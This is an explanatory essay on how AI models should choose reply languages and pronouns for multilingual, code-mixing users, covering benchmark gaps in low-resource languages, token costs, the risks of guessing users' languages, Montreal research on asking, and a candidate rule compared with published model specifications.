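It means "Wow, congratulations! First read the offer letter carefully." The tone is warm and the English words are everyday, but the pronoun and verb ending are respectful. An assistant can follow a user's mood and mix of languages without copying their pronouns.

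The case for copying is stronger in German. Adults generally use the same pronoun with each other and switch from the polite *Sie* to the familiar *du* together, often at the suggestion of the older or more senior person. If a user writes *Kannst du mir helfen?* ("Can you help me?") and the assistant replies with *Sie*, it may seem to reject an offer of familiarity. But the user may not have meant to make one, since people also say *du* to pets and objects. An assistant that isn't sure can often avoid the pronoun, for example by writing *Hier ist der Entwurf* ("Here is the draft").

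## Who is disadvantaged by each choice of reply language?

An assistant may offend a user by picking the wrong pronoun, but picking the wrong language may leave them with an answer they misread or a worse answer than they would have got in English. The assistant's policy for choosing between languages and pronouns determines which users face these problems.

### The costs of replying in English

Replying in English to people who mix languages is hardest on those who read English less well. Bush and colleagues cite figures that 78.8% of people in Curaçao speak mainly Papiamentu at home and 3.8% mainly English. Most islanders also use English, but someone who can chat in English about films may struggle with a letter about their pension. In India, affluent families favour expensive English-medium schools, and Doğruöz and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on how much the cheaper ones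 achieve. English replies there tend to suit people whose parents could pay for good schooling in English.

English replies may also affect a language's status. In an opinion piece from Curaçao, *Whoever Loses the Digital Battle, Loses Their Language*, Vos (2026) argues that AI now determines which language works efficiently in education and administration, and that AI systems "barely speak Papiamentu". Many students there already use English with AI, and an assistant that always answers in English gives them no reason to change.

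But a language can keep its prestige even when its speakers use another one for practical matters. Doğruöz and colleagues describe Saraswat Brahmins in southern India, who speak Konkani among themselves and Kannada with Kannada speakers. After more than four hundred years of contact between the two languages, Konkani still has the higher prestige in that setting. Papiamentu is also well regarded on the islands. The greater danger may be that people stop expecting to read or write it for anything official.

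### How much worse are answers in other languages?

Mirroring disadvantages speakers of low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) measured this in medicine with 1,000 English test items translated into eight other languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one medical statement followed from another.

The five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text. For Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, the gap was 26.8 points. Across all fourteen models, accuracy was lower than in English by 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 points in Zulu.

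Ten of the models also wrote full answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5 for completeness, safety and three other qualities. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones. All eight open models scored worse in the lower-resource languages, by as much as 1.38 points. Across the ten models, 64% of Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed in another one. The overall score combines all five qualities, so it doesn't show how much was missing from the answers.

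In *HealMed*, the question and the answer are in the same language, so a low score could reflect poor reading or poor writing. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) isolated reading by having five models answer the same questions about 150 articles, always in English, while varying the language of the article. Scores, which measured word overlap with a reference answer, averaged 0.456 for English articles and about 17% less for articles in other languages. Most of that loss already appeared with Portuguese, a well-resourced language.

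Part of the drop may be an artefact, because a model that reads an English article can reuse its wording, which raises its word-overlap score. But human judges who didn't know the article's language also preferred the answers based on better-resourced languages, in 61.6% of the comparisons where they chose a winner. So an assistant that replies in English to a message in another language may avoid errors in its writing but still misread the message.

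Users can't easily tell when an answer is worse. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but their answers still read fluently.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

The best models have nearly closed the gap with English on multiple-choice tests. A 2025 version of Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* put Claude Opus 4's score in Yoruba at 78.9% of its English score on a general knowledge test. The current version puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5%, though the comparison is rough because the two versions used different translated tests. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0%, so people who use a cheaper model can still get much worse answers in Yoruba than in English.

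Answering a multiple-choice question in Yoruba also doesn't require a model to write Yoruba. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 models translate English sentences into other languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning was preserved. In the ten lowest-resource languages, the earliest models, from 2024, averaged about 0.33 out of 1, and the best recent ones reach about 0.74. Models have improved rapidly, but they still lose a good deal of meaning in these languages.

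### The cost in tokens

Models process text as tokens, pieces that range from single characters to whole words, and developers usually pay per token. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of beginner programming help and counted the tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The Bengali text took 1.56 times as many tokens as the English, and the Yoruba text took 2.37 times as many. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a Bengali speaker can also fit less of a long conversation or document into it.

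Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the same tokenizer on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and got higher ratios of 3.1 for Yoruba and 6.8 for Amharic. The programming help contained English code and error names in every version, which probably explains part of the difference for Yoruba. This gap has also narrowed, but unevenly. Hindi needed 5.4 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and 1.5 times as many with its 2024 one. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, still found that the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English across the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models.

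Mixed replies can be cheaper. When Roy and colleagues left out the Bengali items that kept a lot of English, the ratio for short explanations rose from 1.55 to 1.79. But at GPT-4o's prices, Bengali input added only about seven cents per thousand short requests. That may matter to a school running a tutor for thousands of pupils, but it is a poor reason to answer someone's medical question in a language they read less well.

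### A medical question in Papiamentu and English

Suppose a parent in Curaçao, whose Papiamentu is stronger than their English, writes:

> Mi yu di 6 aña tin keintura. Can I give her aspirin?

The first sentence means "My 6-year-old has a fever". The answer is no, unless a doctor has prescribed aspirin, because it can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal.

The assistant probably writes more reliable English than Papiamentu, since Papiamentu has fewer digital resources than any language in *HealMed*, on the scale that both *HealMed* and Bush and colleagues use. Its similarity to Spanish and Portuguese may help models, but *HealMed* didn't test Papiamentu.

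The parent needs a reply that is correct and that they understand correctly. With invented figures, and assuming that the two are independent, the chance of both is:

| Reply | Correct | Understood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Papiamentu from a strong model | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Papiamentu from a weak model | 75% | 98% | 74% |

Even when a model is most accurate in English, replying in the parent's language can be worth a small loss of accuracy if the parent understands much more. If the model is weak in that language, the loss is too large.

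The figures count all failures equally, but some do more harm than others. A parent who gets lost in an English explanation will often notice and can ask again, while one who reads a fluent but wrong sentence in Papiamentu has no reason to doubt it. For example, *No duna bo yu aspirin* means "Don't give your child aspirin", and leaving out the first word reverses the meaning.

A full reply in both languages lets the parent check one version against the other. But it is twice as long, which is unwelcome when a child is ill, and if the versions disagree, the parent may not know which to trust.

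The assistant could instead write in Papiamentu and keep the key terms in English:

> No duna bo yu aspirin, pasobra e por kousa Reye's syndrome.

The second half means "because it can cause Reye's syndrome". The parent can look up the English term or show it to a pharmacist. But keeping the medical terms in English doesn't prevent mistakes in the Papiamentu words, and here a mistake with *no* would be dangerous. A strong model should therefore explain in Papiamentu, keep the medical terms in English and repeat the main warning as a full English sentence, "Do not give her aspirin." A weaker model should explain in plain English and add only the warning in Papiamentu, since it is less likely to make a mistake in a short, simple sentence. Dutch medical terms may be more useful than English ones, because Dutch is the language of administration on the island and the parent may know some of them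 from letters or leaflets.

The assistant can search in English whichever language it replies in. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models answered medical questions in low-resource languages best when they had search results in both English and the language of the question. Translating the parent's whole message into English first may also help some models, but *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a comparison of Polish and English, warns of delays, translation errors and privacy risks.

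The language of the question also doesn't show which country's medical advice applies. The parent could be living in Rotterdam, where the guidelines and emergency number may differ. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting them, while medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues also found no research on which approach helps patients more, even though one earlier study concluded that it is "better to ask in English".

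A developer can't learn how good a model's Papiamentu is by asking the model. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that rewording the question changed models' answers about which languages they support. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) used a better method for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Two health professionals who spoke Tetun natively rated translations separately for medical accuracy and fluency, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

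### Is it fair to guess a user's first language?

An assistant could avoid some of these disadvantages if it knew which language each user read best. Jang and colleagues propose inferring this from earlier conversations, and a developer might also be tempted to infer it from users' names or mistakes in English.

A user's name is poor evidence of which language they want a reply in. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that models could infer ethnicity from names in US voter files with up to 84.7% accuracy, so even the best result was wrong for about 15% of people. A correct guess about ethnicity can also lead to a wrong guess about language. For example, someone called Kim whose grandparents moved from Korea to Los Angeles may not read Korean.

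Mistakes in English are weak evidence that a user's first language is not English, since native speakers make them too. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that a model read a researcher's papers and inferred "a potential non-native English writing background" from "slightly awkward phrasing". The paper describes this inference as potentially offensive.

Even if a classifier is accurate, many of its language switches can be mistakes when few people want one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people who write in English would prefer replies in another language, and that a classifier is right about 90% of the people in each group. It would correctly switch languages for 90 people and wrongly switch for 90 of the other 900, so half of its switches would be mistakes.

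A correct guess about a user's first language can do harm by revealing something private. A person's first language often correlates with their nationality, ethnicity or migration status, as *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (2026) points out. An unexpected reply in Spanish on a shared screen could reveal to colleagues something the user had chosen not to mention. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a widening gap between what models can infer about people and what people expect them to infer, so the user may not realize they had revealed anything.

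The guess might also affect the content of the reply. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing influenced models' answers about medicine, salaries and government benefits. They didn't report on first language, but a note that someone has "limited English" could plausibly lead a model to leave out details as well as change language.

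Treating everyone alike avoids these mistakes but still disadvantages some people. If the assistant always replied in English, all 100 people in the example would keep getting replies in a language they didn't want. Replying in the language of the message would be fairer, but people who write in English only because they expect the assistant to fail at their own language would still get English replies.

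The best compromise depends on where the assistant's evidence about the user's languages comes from. A parent who writes in Papiamentu has chosen to show that they know it, and the assistant can use it without concluding anything about their ethnicity or schooling. Names reveal more and are less reliable, so an assistant shouldn't use them to choose a language. Earlier conversations can be useful if users can see and correct what the assistant has inferred from them. When the evidence is weak, adding a sentence in the other language does less harm than switching the whole reply.

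### Who decides what counts as standard?

An assistant that replies in Papiamentu also has to choose how to spell it. The word for "with" is *ku* in Curaçao and *cu* in Aruba, where the spelling stays closer to the words' origins. Both varieties share one international language code, so a software setting based on that code doesn't specify which spelling to use. An assistant that standardized spelling might "correct" an Aruban's spelling to Curaçao's.

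Governments and language academies usually set written standards, and developers add their own preferences when they choose training data and tests. *M-GATE* includes a language only if it has a widely accepted standard, settled spelling and an institution that codifies its rules. This excludes Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. The criteria make it easier to mark answers right or wrong, but the paper acknowledges that they favour languages with institutional support. If other developers use the same criteria, speakers of languages without an agreed standard will have less evidence to show that models serve them badly.

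How people write a well-supported language can also put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research finding that language models favour standard academic English over the other varieties that multilingual students use.

Replying in a minority language doesn't help that language if the replies are bad. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how websites full of machine-translation mistakes later become training data, including some made by well-meaning people who wanted more text online in a small language. An assistant that wrote poor Papiamentu for thousands of users could add to this problem, and learners might take its mistakes for correct usage.

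Speakers have more say when they build the technology themselves. The Curaçao Chronicle (2026) reports that the leader of LengaGPT, a project to build a Papiamentu model from Papiamentu text, met local organizations in June 2026 to discuss its development and use. A local model would still have to choose between *ku* and *cu*, or learn to follow the user's spelling.

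## When should an assistant ask which language to use?

An assistant that can't tell which language a user wants could ask. Asking is more respectful than guessing from someone's name, but it takes the user's time, and the user may read something into the question. Much of the research on how people handle this comes from Montreal, where staff and customers who have never met often have to choose between French and English.

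### Asking strangers in Montreal

*Bonjour, hello?* (Heller, 1978) examined conversations at a Montreal hospital and a restaurant in the late 1970s, as a new law made French the language of work in Quebec. According to Hänggi (2023), who reviews the study, Heller found that open questions about language had become a routine part of conversations between strangers, often at the start.

Heller's 1982 chapter *Negotiations of language choice in Montreal* describes every encounter between strangers in the city as "a political act", and quotes a newspaper article by a customer who was buying socks. The clerk greeted her with "Bonjour", and she asked in French for a beige pair. The clerk then asked for her size in English. The customer answered in English, paid, thanked the clerk and left, silently cursing. The clerk may have meant to be helpful, and had no way of knowing that the switch had annoyed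 her. An assistant that takes a user's cooperation as approval could likewise spend months replying in a language the user doesn't want.

A wrong guess may also discourage people from using a language. In *Switches to English during French Service Encounters*, McNaughton and McDonough had 17 second-language speakers of French in Montreal fill in questionnaires after speaking to service staff. The speakers were more willing to communicate in French when the staff had not switched to English. The study was small and exploratory, and staff may have switched more often with speakers who were already hesitant.

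Asking can annoy people too. In *Language preference, language-switching and non-verbal cues*, Jarvis, Miklavcic and Imoli report on psychiatric services at a Montreal hospital. When an interviewer asked a fully bilingual patient which language they preferred to use with their doctor, the patient replied, "It doesn't matter, why do you always ask this?" But patients who spoke only French were irritated when staff didn't address them in it, and one English speaker's greatest fear was ending up in a French environment, unable to communicate. The question matters to patients like these, but staff can't always tell in advance who they are.

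Elsewhere, people seem to ask less often. Hänggi cites studies of a university front desk, railway ticket counters and a border customs office in which people seldom asked outright which language to use. Mondada (2018), in *Greetings as a device to find out and establish the language*, explains that people usually settle the language by exchanging greetings, because each person's greeting shows a language they can use. They asked outright only when the greetings didn't match, or when one or both were missing.

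### "Bonjour-Hi"

Many Montreal shops now greet customers with "Bonjour-Hi", similar to the "bonjour, hello?" that Heller recorded. The customer answers in either language and the conversation continues in it, so nobody has to state a preference. Language Log's *Much ado about Montreal greetings* describes the phrase as advertising service in the customer's choice of language. In *Strategic ambiguity*, Heller explains more generally that mixing languages can help because it avoids the conflict that choosing one would bring. The hosts of a "Spanglish" radio station in Los Angeles similarly answer calls in a mixture of Spanish and English and let the caller's reply determine the language of the conversation.

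The share of Montreal businesses that greeted customers in both French and English rose from about 4% in 2010 to 11.9% in 2023, while the share that greeted them only in French fell from 84.2% to 71.0% (CTV News, *French-only greetings drop in Montreal as 'bonjour, hi' gains popularity*, 2024).

But some people object even to this unspoken offer. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Politics of Bonjour Hi* (2017) describes a unanimous vote in Quebec's National Assembly to ask merchants to say only "bonjour". According to Global News' *No more ‘bonjour-hi’?* (2024), Montreal's mayor made a similar appeal in 2024, arguing that visitors know they are coming to a French-speaking city. Yet CTV News' *The use of French is declining in shops* reports that customers, especially young people, are increasingly indifferent to the language of greeting and service.

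An assistant that speaks first can greet users in both languages, as the shops do. The chatbot in the Curaçao and Aruba study opened every conversation in English, which probably encouraged students to answer in English. "Bon dia! Hello!" would have given them a freer choice. In most text chats, though, the user writes first, and a user's greeting is weak evidence of the language they want. At a Montreal company, Heller recorded English speakers who opened in French and then continued in English, as in "Bonjour Hélène how's the suntan?" An assistant should give more weight to the language of the request than to the language of the greeting.

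### Weighing a question against a guess

Suppose an assistant's best guess about the language is right with probability *p*. A reply in the wrong language costs the user *c*, in wasted time and irritation, and a question costs them *q*. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Asking costs *q* every time but, if the user gives a clear answer, leads to the right language. So asking pays when

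(1 − *p*) × *c* > *q*.

Consider two messages from a French-English bilingual in Montreal. One is a quick question about flour:

> How many grams in a cup de farine?

The other asks for a two-page letter, "with all the dates when the heat was off":

> J'ai besoin d'une lettre for my landlord, with toutes les dates when the heat was off.

The numbers below are illustrative, and the unit is the cost of getting one short answer in the wrong language.

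| | Flour question | Letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is right (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cost of the wrong language (*c*) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a question (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of guessing | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Better choice | Guess | Ask |
| Asking pays if *p* is below | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The last row comes from rearranging the inequality to *p* < 1 − *q*/*c*. The assistant could be much less sure about the flour question and should still just answer, but it should ask about the letter unless it is almost certain. Overconfidence can therefore lead it to skip a question well worth asking, for example if it put its chance of being right at 0.95 when the true figure was 0.6.

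The value of *c* varies from person to person. It is close to zero for the bilingual patient in the hospital, but Oh and colleagues' annotators said that most wrong-language replies would at least make them uncomfortable. An assistant that doesn't know its user has to use an average value.

The wording of the question affects *q*. Users have to classify themselves to answer "Which language do you prefer?", and that makes the choice awkward in Montreal. They can answer "Does your landlord read English or French?" without doing so, and they probably know the answer. The question itself can be worded as *English ou français?*, which is short enough for speakers of either language to understand. If the assistant needs to ask for the dates anyway, asking about the language in the same message takes the user very little extra effort.

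### Answering first and offering to switch

An assistant can answer in the language it thinks is most likely, instead of asking, and add a button or a short line offering the other. This reduces *c*, because the user can correct a mistake in seconds. Suppose reading the offer adds a loss of 0.02, and the offer reduces the loss from a wrong answer about flour from 1 to 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06, which is lower than for guessing silently or asking.

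Even for the letter, guessing and offering to switch would be better than asking if it brought *c* below 0.7, since 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.3. That is plausible if the user notices the wrong language in the first line and a new version takes a few seconds. It is much less plausible if the assistant works on a report for an hour, or sends the letter to the landlord itself. An assistant therefore has more reason to ask first when it will do more before the user sees anything.

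When an assistant is unsure which language to use, it can give a short answer in both. "About 120 g / environ 120 g" removes most of the risk of a wrong guess and adds only a few words. For a two-page letter, a second version would add two pages, so it is better to ask which language the user wants.

The nudging program in the Hindi-English experiment used another method to find out which language to use without asking. It added a little Hindi and checked how the user responded.

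### Giving users the controls

Zhu and Zhao built a chatbot called Mirrios to find out what multilingual people would do if they could set the language themselves. It ran on GPT-4 and worked in Chinese and English. Before a reply, users could choose the language for that message or for the whole conversation. They could also type words into a box labelled "Fix to", and the next reply would keep each concept in the language the user had typed it in. Someone who entered "dumplings" would see the English word even in a Chinese reply. After a reply, users could translate a single phrase, a message or the entire conversation.

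Twelve students fluent in both languages tried two layouts for about 20 minutes each, using them to plan a trip or learn about other cultures. One layout showed a translation beside the original, and the other replaced the original with the translation. The average rankings imply that 11 of the 12 preferred to see both versions. Seven preferred to change the language after reading the reply, and five preferred to set it beforehand.

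This division matters for clarifying questions, which depend on people knowing what they want before they see it. One participant wanted "to see the message and then react". Another said that language support doesn't matter until there is something you don't understand. For people like these, an easy way to translate one phrase would be more useful than a question at the start.

Some participants wanted replies in a different language from the one they wrote in, which an assistant could not have inferred from the language of their messages. One typed in English because it was more convenient, but set the replies to Chinese because they read Chinese faster. Another wanted to supply an outline in Chinese and get the finished text in English.

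Zhu and Zhao conclude that multilingual users' preferences are difficult to predict, but they did not test whether a model could predict them. Their results also show some clear patterns. Participants often wanted names and technical terms in the original language or the one in which they had first learned them. And once a user has said that they read Chinese faster, the language they want for an ordinary explanation is no longer hard to guess. The evidence shows, more narrowly, that the language of a message is a poor guide to some people's preferences.

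The study can't show how much the controls improved people's experience, because it didn't test a version without them. The researchers also encouraged participants to try every feature, so it's unclear how many would use them in everyday life. One participant found setting everything by hand "too much work". Zhu and Zhao therefore recommend combining the controls with an assistant that learns from how people use them.

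### Saved settings and remembered corrections

A saved language setting takes one decision and raises *p* in every later conversation. Institutions have long kept such settings on paper. According to MUHC's *I received a reminder slip in English confirming my appointment*, a Montreal hospital records the language patients speak when they get their hospital card, and patients who get an email in the wrong language can reply to ask for a change. This is a good model for assistants because the default takes no effort and a correction takes one sentence. Its weakness is that people may prefer to read in a different language from the one they speak at a desk.

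A language setting helps only with the kinds of text it covers. The participant who read Chinese faster could set it as the language for explanations, and *p* for those would be close to 1. That setting wouldn't indicate which language a landlord reads, so the assistant should still ask about the letter. Two separate settings, one for replies to the user and one for texts the user will send to others, would be clearer than a single "preferred language" menu, and the one for texts could default to "ask me".

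An assistant can also remember corrections, but it has to decide how widely each one applies. Suppose it writes the letter to the landlord in French and the user replies, "In English, please." The user might mean this letter, all letters to this landlord, all letters, or everything from now on. Using English for all letters to this landlord is a reasonable guess, but switching every later reply to English would probably create new mistakes. Zhu and Zhao imagine an assistant that generalizes more broadly. When their fictional user, Alice, fixes the names of a few street foods in Chinese, it infers that she wants other cultural terms in Chinese too. They would let users edit what the assistant had learned, which makes such broad inferences less risky.

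The calculation for the flour question changes if the assistant can remember the user's answers and corrections. If the user corrects a wrong guess, the mistake happens only once, so guessing has an expected loss of 0.1 however many similar questions follow, compared with 0.3 for asking at the start. But if the user keeps quiet, like the customer who bought the socks, the expected loss grows by 0.1 with each question. By the fourth question it has reached 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 for asking once and remembering the answer. Asking once is therefore most worthwhile with people who will use the assistant often and are unlikely to correct it.

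### Voice

Several of these options work less well in speech. In text, the assistant can ask with a pair of buttons that the user can ignore, but a spoken question holds up the conversation until the user answers, so *q* is higher. A listener also can't skip the half of a bilingual reply they don't need, as a reader can. The side-by-side layout that nearly all the Mirrios participants preferred has no spoken equivalent.

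A wrong guess can also burden the user more in speech than in text, especially if they feel obliged to answer in the language the assistant used. Cihan and colleagues cite research in which some bilingual people found that talking to a voice assistant took significantly more effort in their second language than in their first.

Bilingual greetings work well in voice assistants. They take about a second, and the user's reply shows which language to continue in. The assistant must be listening for both languages, though, because one set to recognize only English might not understand a reply in French.

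People can also agree to use different languages for speaking and listening. Jarvis and colleagues describe a meeting at the Montreal hospital between a psychiatrist, an English-speaking patient and her French-speaking husband. The psychiatrist checked in French that the husband understood English, explained that English was easier for the consultation, and invited him to speak French if he preferred. He chose English, but said he would switch to French if he couldn't find the words. A voice assistant that speaks one language much better than another could similarly offer to speak the stronger one while users reply in either.

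## How could the behaviour be written down as a rule?

An assistant that greets, guesses or asks differently from one day to the next is hard to use, so its developer has to give it consistent instructions about language. Developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

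OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains why it includes default behaviours. A model could in theory work out what to do from general principles, but doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model less predictable. Predictability matters a good deal for language, because some users avoid mixing languages when they can't tell which one the reply will be in.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

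OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its instructions for particular products, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user. Below all of these are "guidelines", defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the assistant follows the later one.

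OpenAI released a new version of the document on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

Two rules in the 2025 version come close to addressing mixed language, but they imply opposite answers. Under the rule on tone, the assistant should be professional by default, but users can change this by how they write, so someone who types "yooooooooo" should get "Yo! What's up?" Under the rule on accents in voice conversations, the assistant should not change the way it speaks unless the user explicitly asks. For example, it should not adopt a Nepalese accent because a user asks about Mount Everest. If the user requests that accent, the assistant should use it without adding remarks about brave sherpas.

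Neither rule covers a typed message that mixes languages. If language is treated like tone, writing in a mix of Hindi and English counts as a request for a similar reply. If it is treated like an accent, the user has to ask for it explicitly, and an assistant that began in English would stay in English after the user switched to Hindi.

The comparison with tone seems better. An unrequested accent is offensive because it rests on a guess about who the user is. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes, and the assistant wrongly suggests dishes from the culture it has inferred. Replying in Hindi to someone who has just written in Hindi involves no such guess. Copying a dialect's grammar is closer to putting on an accent, for the reasons given earlier.

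Both rules may now be out of date. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The new version has a section on context that is more useful here. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes its main points:

- The model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.
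- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

Under these principles, a user who once asked for a letter in English has not asked for English in every later conversation. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A rule about language would have the same weakness if its only example were a French question with a French answer.

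Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, with a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Character may be the better guide in situations nobody foresaw, but it doesn't settle a question like this one. A considerate bilingual person could answer the message about the meeting in Hindi, English or both, so users would still not know which to expect.

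### Latest message, user profile or task?

The simplest rule is to reply in the language of the latest message. It needs no memory and it follows users when they switch. But suppose that someone has asked three questions in Hindi about paying an electricity bill, and then pastes this and nothing else:

> Transaction declined. Your bank has blocked this payment.

Under the rule, the assistant replies in English, although the only English words are the bank's. The user presumably wants a Hindi explanation of what went wrong.

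A stable profile would get that case right, because it would record that the user prefers Hindi. It fails when people want different languages for different parts of their lives. Suppose an assistant has built a profile from months of office work in English, and one evening the user writes:

> Maa ki report aayi hai, doctor ne kaha stone hai. Ab kya karna chahiye?

This means "Mum's report has come, and the doctor says it's a stone. What should we do now?" Someone who has written the whole message in Hindi probably wants a Hindi answer, perhaps to read aloud to their mother, even though the profile suggests English. The profile is accurate about the user's job but isn't useful for this conversation.

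The third kind of rule follows the task, using the language of the instruction for explanations and that of the text for edits, as Oh and colleagues do. Now suppose the user has mentioned that their grandfather reads only Hindi. They paste an English letter from his bank and write:

> Make this letter simpler for him.

Simplifying a letter could count as either editing or explaining. The rule calls for English in both cases because the instruction and the letter are both in English, so the grandfather can't read the result.

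### A candidate rule

The following rule draws together the evidence and arguments so far. No developer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. To choose a language for each part of the reply, the assistant goes through the first four clauses in order and stops at the first that gives an answer. The other three clauses apply whatever the language. "Operator" means the business or developer that builds a product on the model.

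1. Follow explicit instructions about language, script or formality. If the operator and the user conflict, follow the operator.
2. Write any text meant for someone else in the language that its reader needs.
3. Write to the user in the language they read most easily, if they have said or clearly shown which one that is.
4. Otherwise, use the matrix language of their latest message, ignoring anything quoted or pasted.
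5. Keep the user's own terms and script.
6. Mix languages no more than the user does.
7. Decide again at every turn.

Clause 3 applies when there is evidence that the user finds one language easier. Months of English office work don't show that someone finds English easier than Hindi, so the clause doesn't apply to the question about the mother's report, and the assistant answers in Hindi under clause 4. Mistakes in a language aren't enough evidence either, since the user may be learning it and want to carry on. A user's statement that they didn't follow the English explanation would be better evidence. If someone says they want to practise a language, that is an instruction, and clause 1 applies.

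Clause 4 needs a tie-break for messages with more than one matrix language. The assistant could use the language of the clause that contains the request, unless the user's earlier messages were mostly in the other. When the latest message is entirely pasted, as in the blocked-payment example, the assistant should use the language of the last words the user wrote themselves.

Clause 6 sets only an upper limit. If a user writes in Hindi with four English words, the reply can use fewer.

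Clause 7 doesn't cancel earlier instructions. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells its model to assume the earlier context still applies where plausible, and to consider how much time has passed. If a user asks for a letter with "In English, please", that instruction should therefore apply to the next revision of the letter, but not to a question about dinner a week later.

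In OpenAI's terms, clauses 2 to 7 should be guidelines, which context can override. Users seldom say which language they want, so if only an explicit request could change the default, the assistant would ignore most of the evidence they give it.

### Which clauses rest on evidence?

| Clause | Evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit instructions | Some French Canadians asked in English for service in French, and a student in the Curaçao and Aruba study asked in English for Papiamentu | Ranking the operator above the user |
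| 2. The reader of the text | Korean-English annotators expected an edited text to stay in its own language | What an unknown reader needs |
| 3. Easiest language | Korean-English bilinguals usually chose L1 replies for people with a limited L2 | How clearly the user must have shown it |
| 4. Matrix language | Korean-English annotators expected replies in it | The tie-break |
| 5. Terms and script | Chinese-English users often wanted names and technical terms kept | Keeping the script |
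| 6. Limit on mixing | Some Hindi-English users disliked a bot that mixed | Using the user's own level as the limit |
| 7. Deciding again | Many students in Curaçao and Aruba changed language between messages | How long an instruction lasts |

Clauses 3 and 4 have the most direct support, though all of it comes from Korean and English. The two clauses conflict whenever someone frames a question in their weaker language. Putting clause 3 first follows Jang and colleagues, but their participants clearly supported that order only for people with a limited second language, so clause 3 should apply only when the difference in ability is large.

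Clause 2 matters most when a user asks for new writing, but there it rests mostly on judgement. The evidence for it concerns edits, and new writing has no original text for the assistant to follow.

Clause 6 has the weakest support. Many participants in the 2020 Hindi-English experiment liked the mixing, although the bots sometimes mixed more than they did. The limit makes the assistant somewhat less enjoyable for people like them, but it avoids annoying people who dislike mixing. It also doesn't help someone who writes in English because they doubt that the assistant knows Hindi, since they will never see any Hindi unless they use it first or find a setting.

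### Applying the rule to the message about the meeting

In the request *Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai, can you draft a mail to my manager?*, the user doesn't say which language to use, so the assistant moves to clause 2 for the email. The user also hasn't said which language the manager reads, but English is the best guess, so the assistant can draft the email in English and offer a Hindi version.

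For the assistant's own remarks, clause 3 gives no answer, because the user has written comfortably in both languages. Clause 4 gives a tie, and the tie-break gives English:

> Here's a draft. I can also write it in Hindi if your manager would prefer that.

*Zaroor, yeh raha draft* would have been about as good. The tie-break is there to make the assistant predictable, and it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that this user wants English. The next few messages could easily change the result:

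| User's next message | The email | The assistant's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| *Thoda aur polite kar do* ("Make it a bit more polite") | Still English, because the reader is the same | Hindi in Latin letters |
| *Sir ko Hindi pasand hai* ("Sir prefers Hindi") | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
| "Perfect, thanks. What time is it in London?" | Finished | English |

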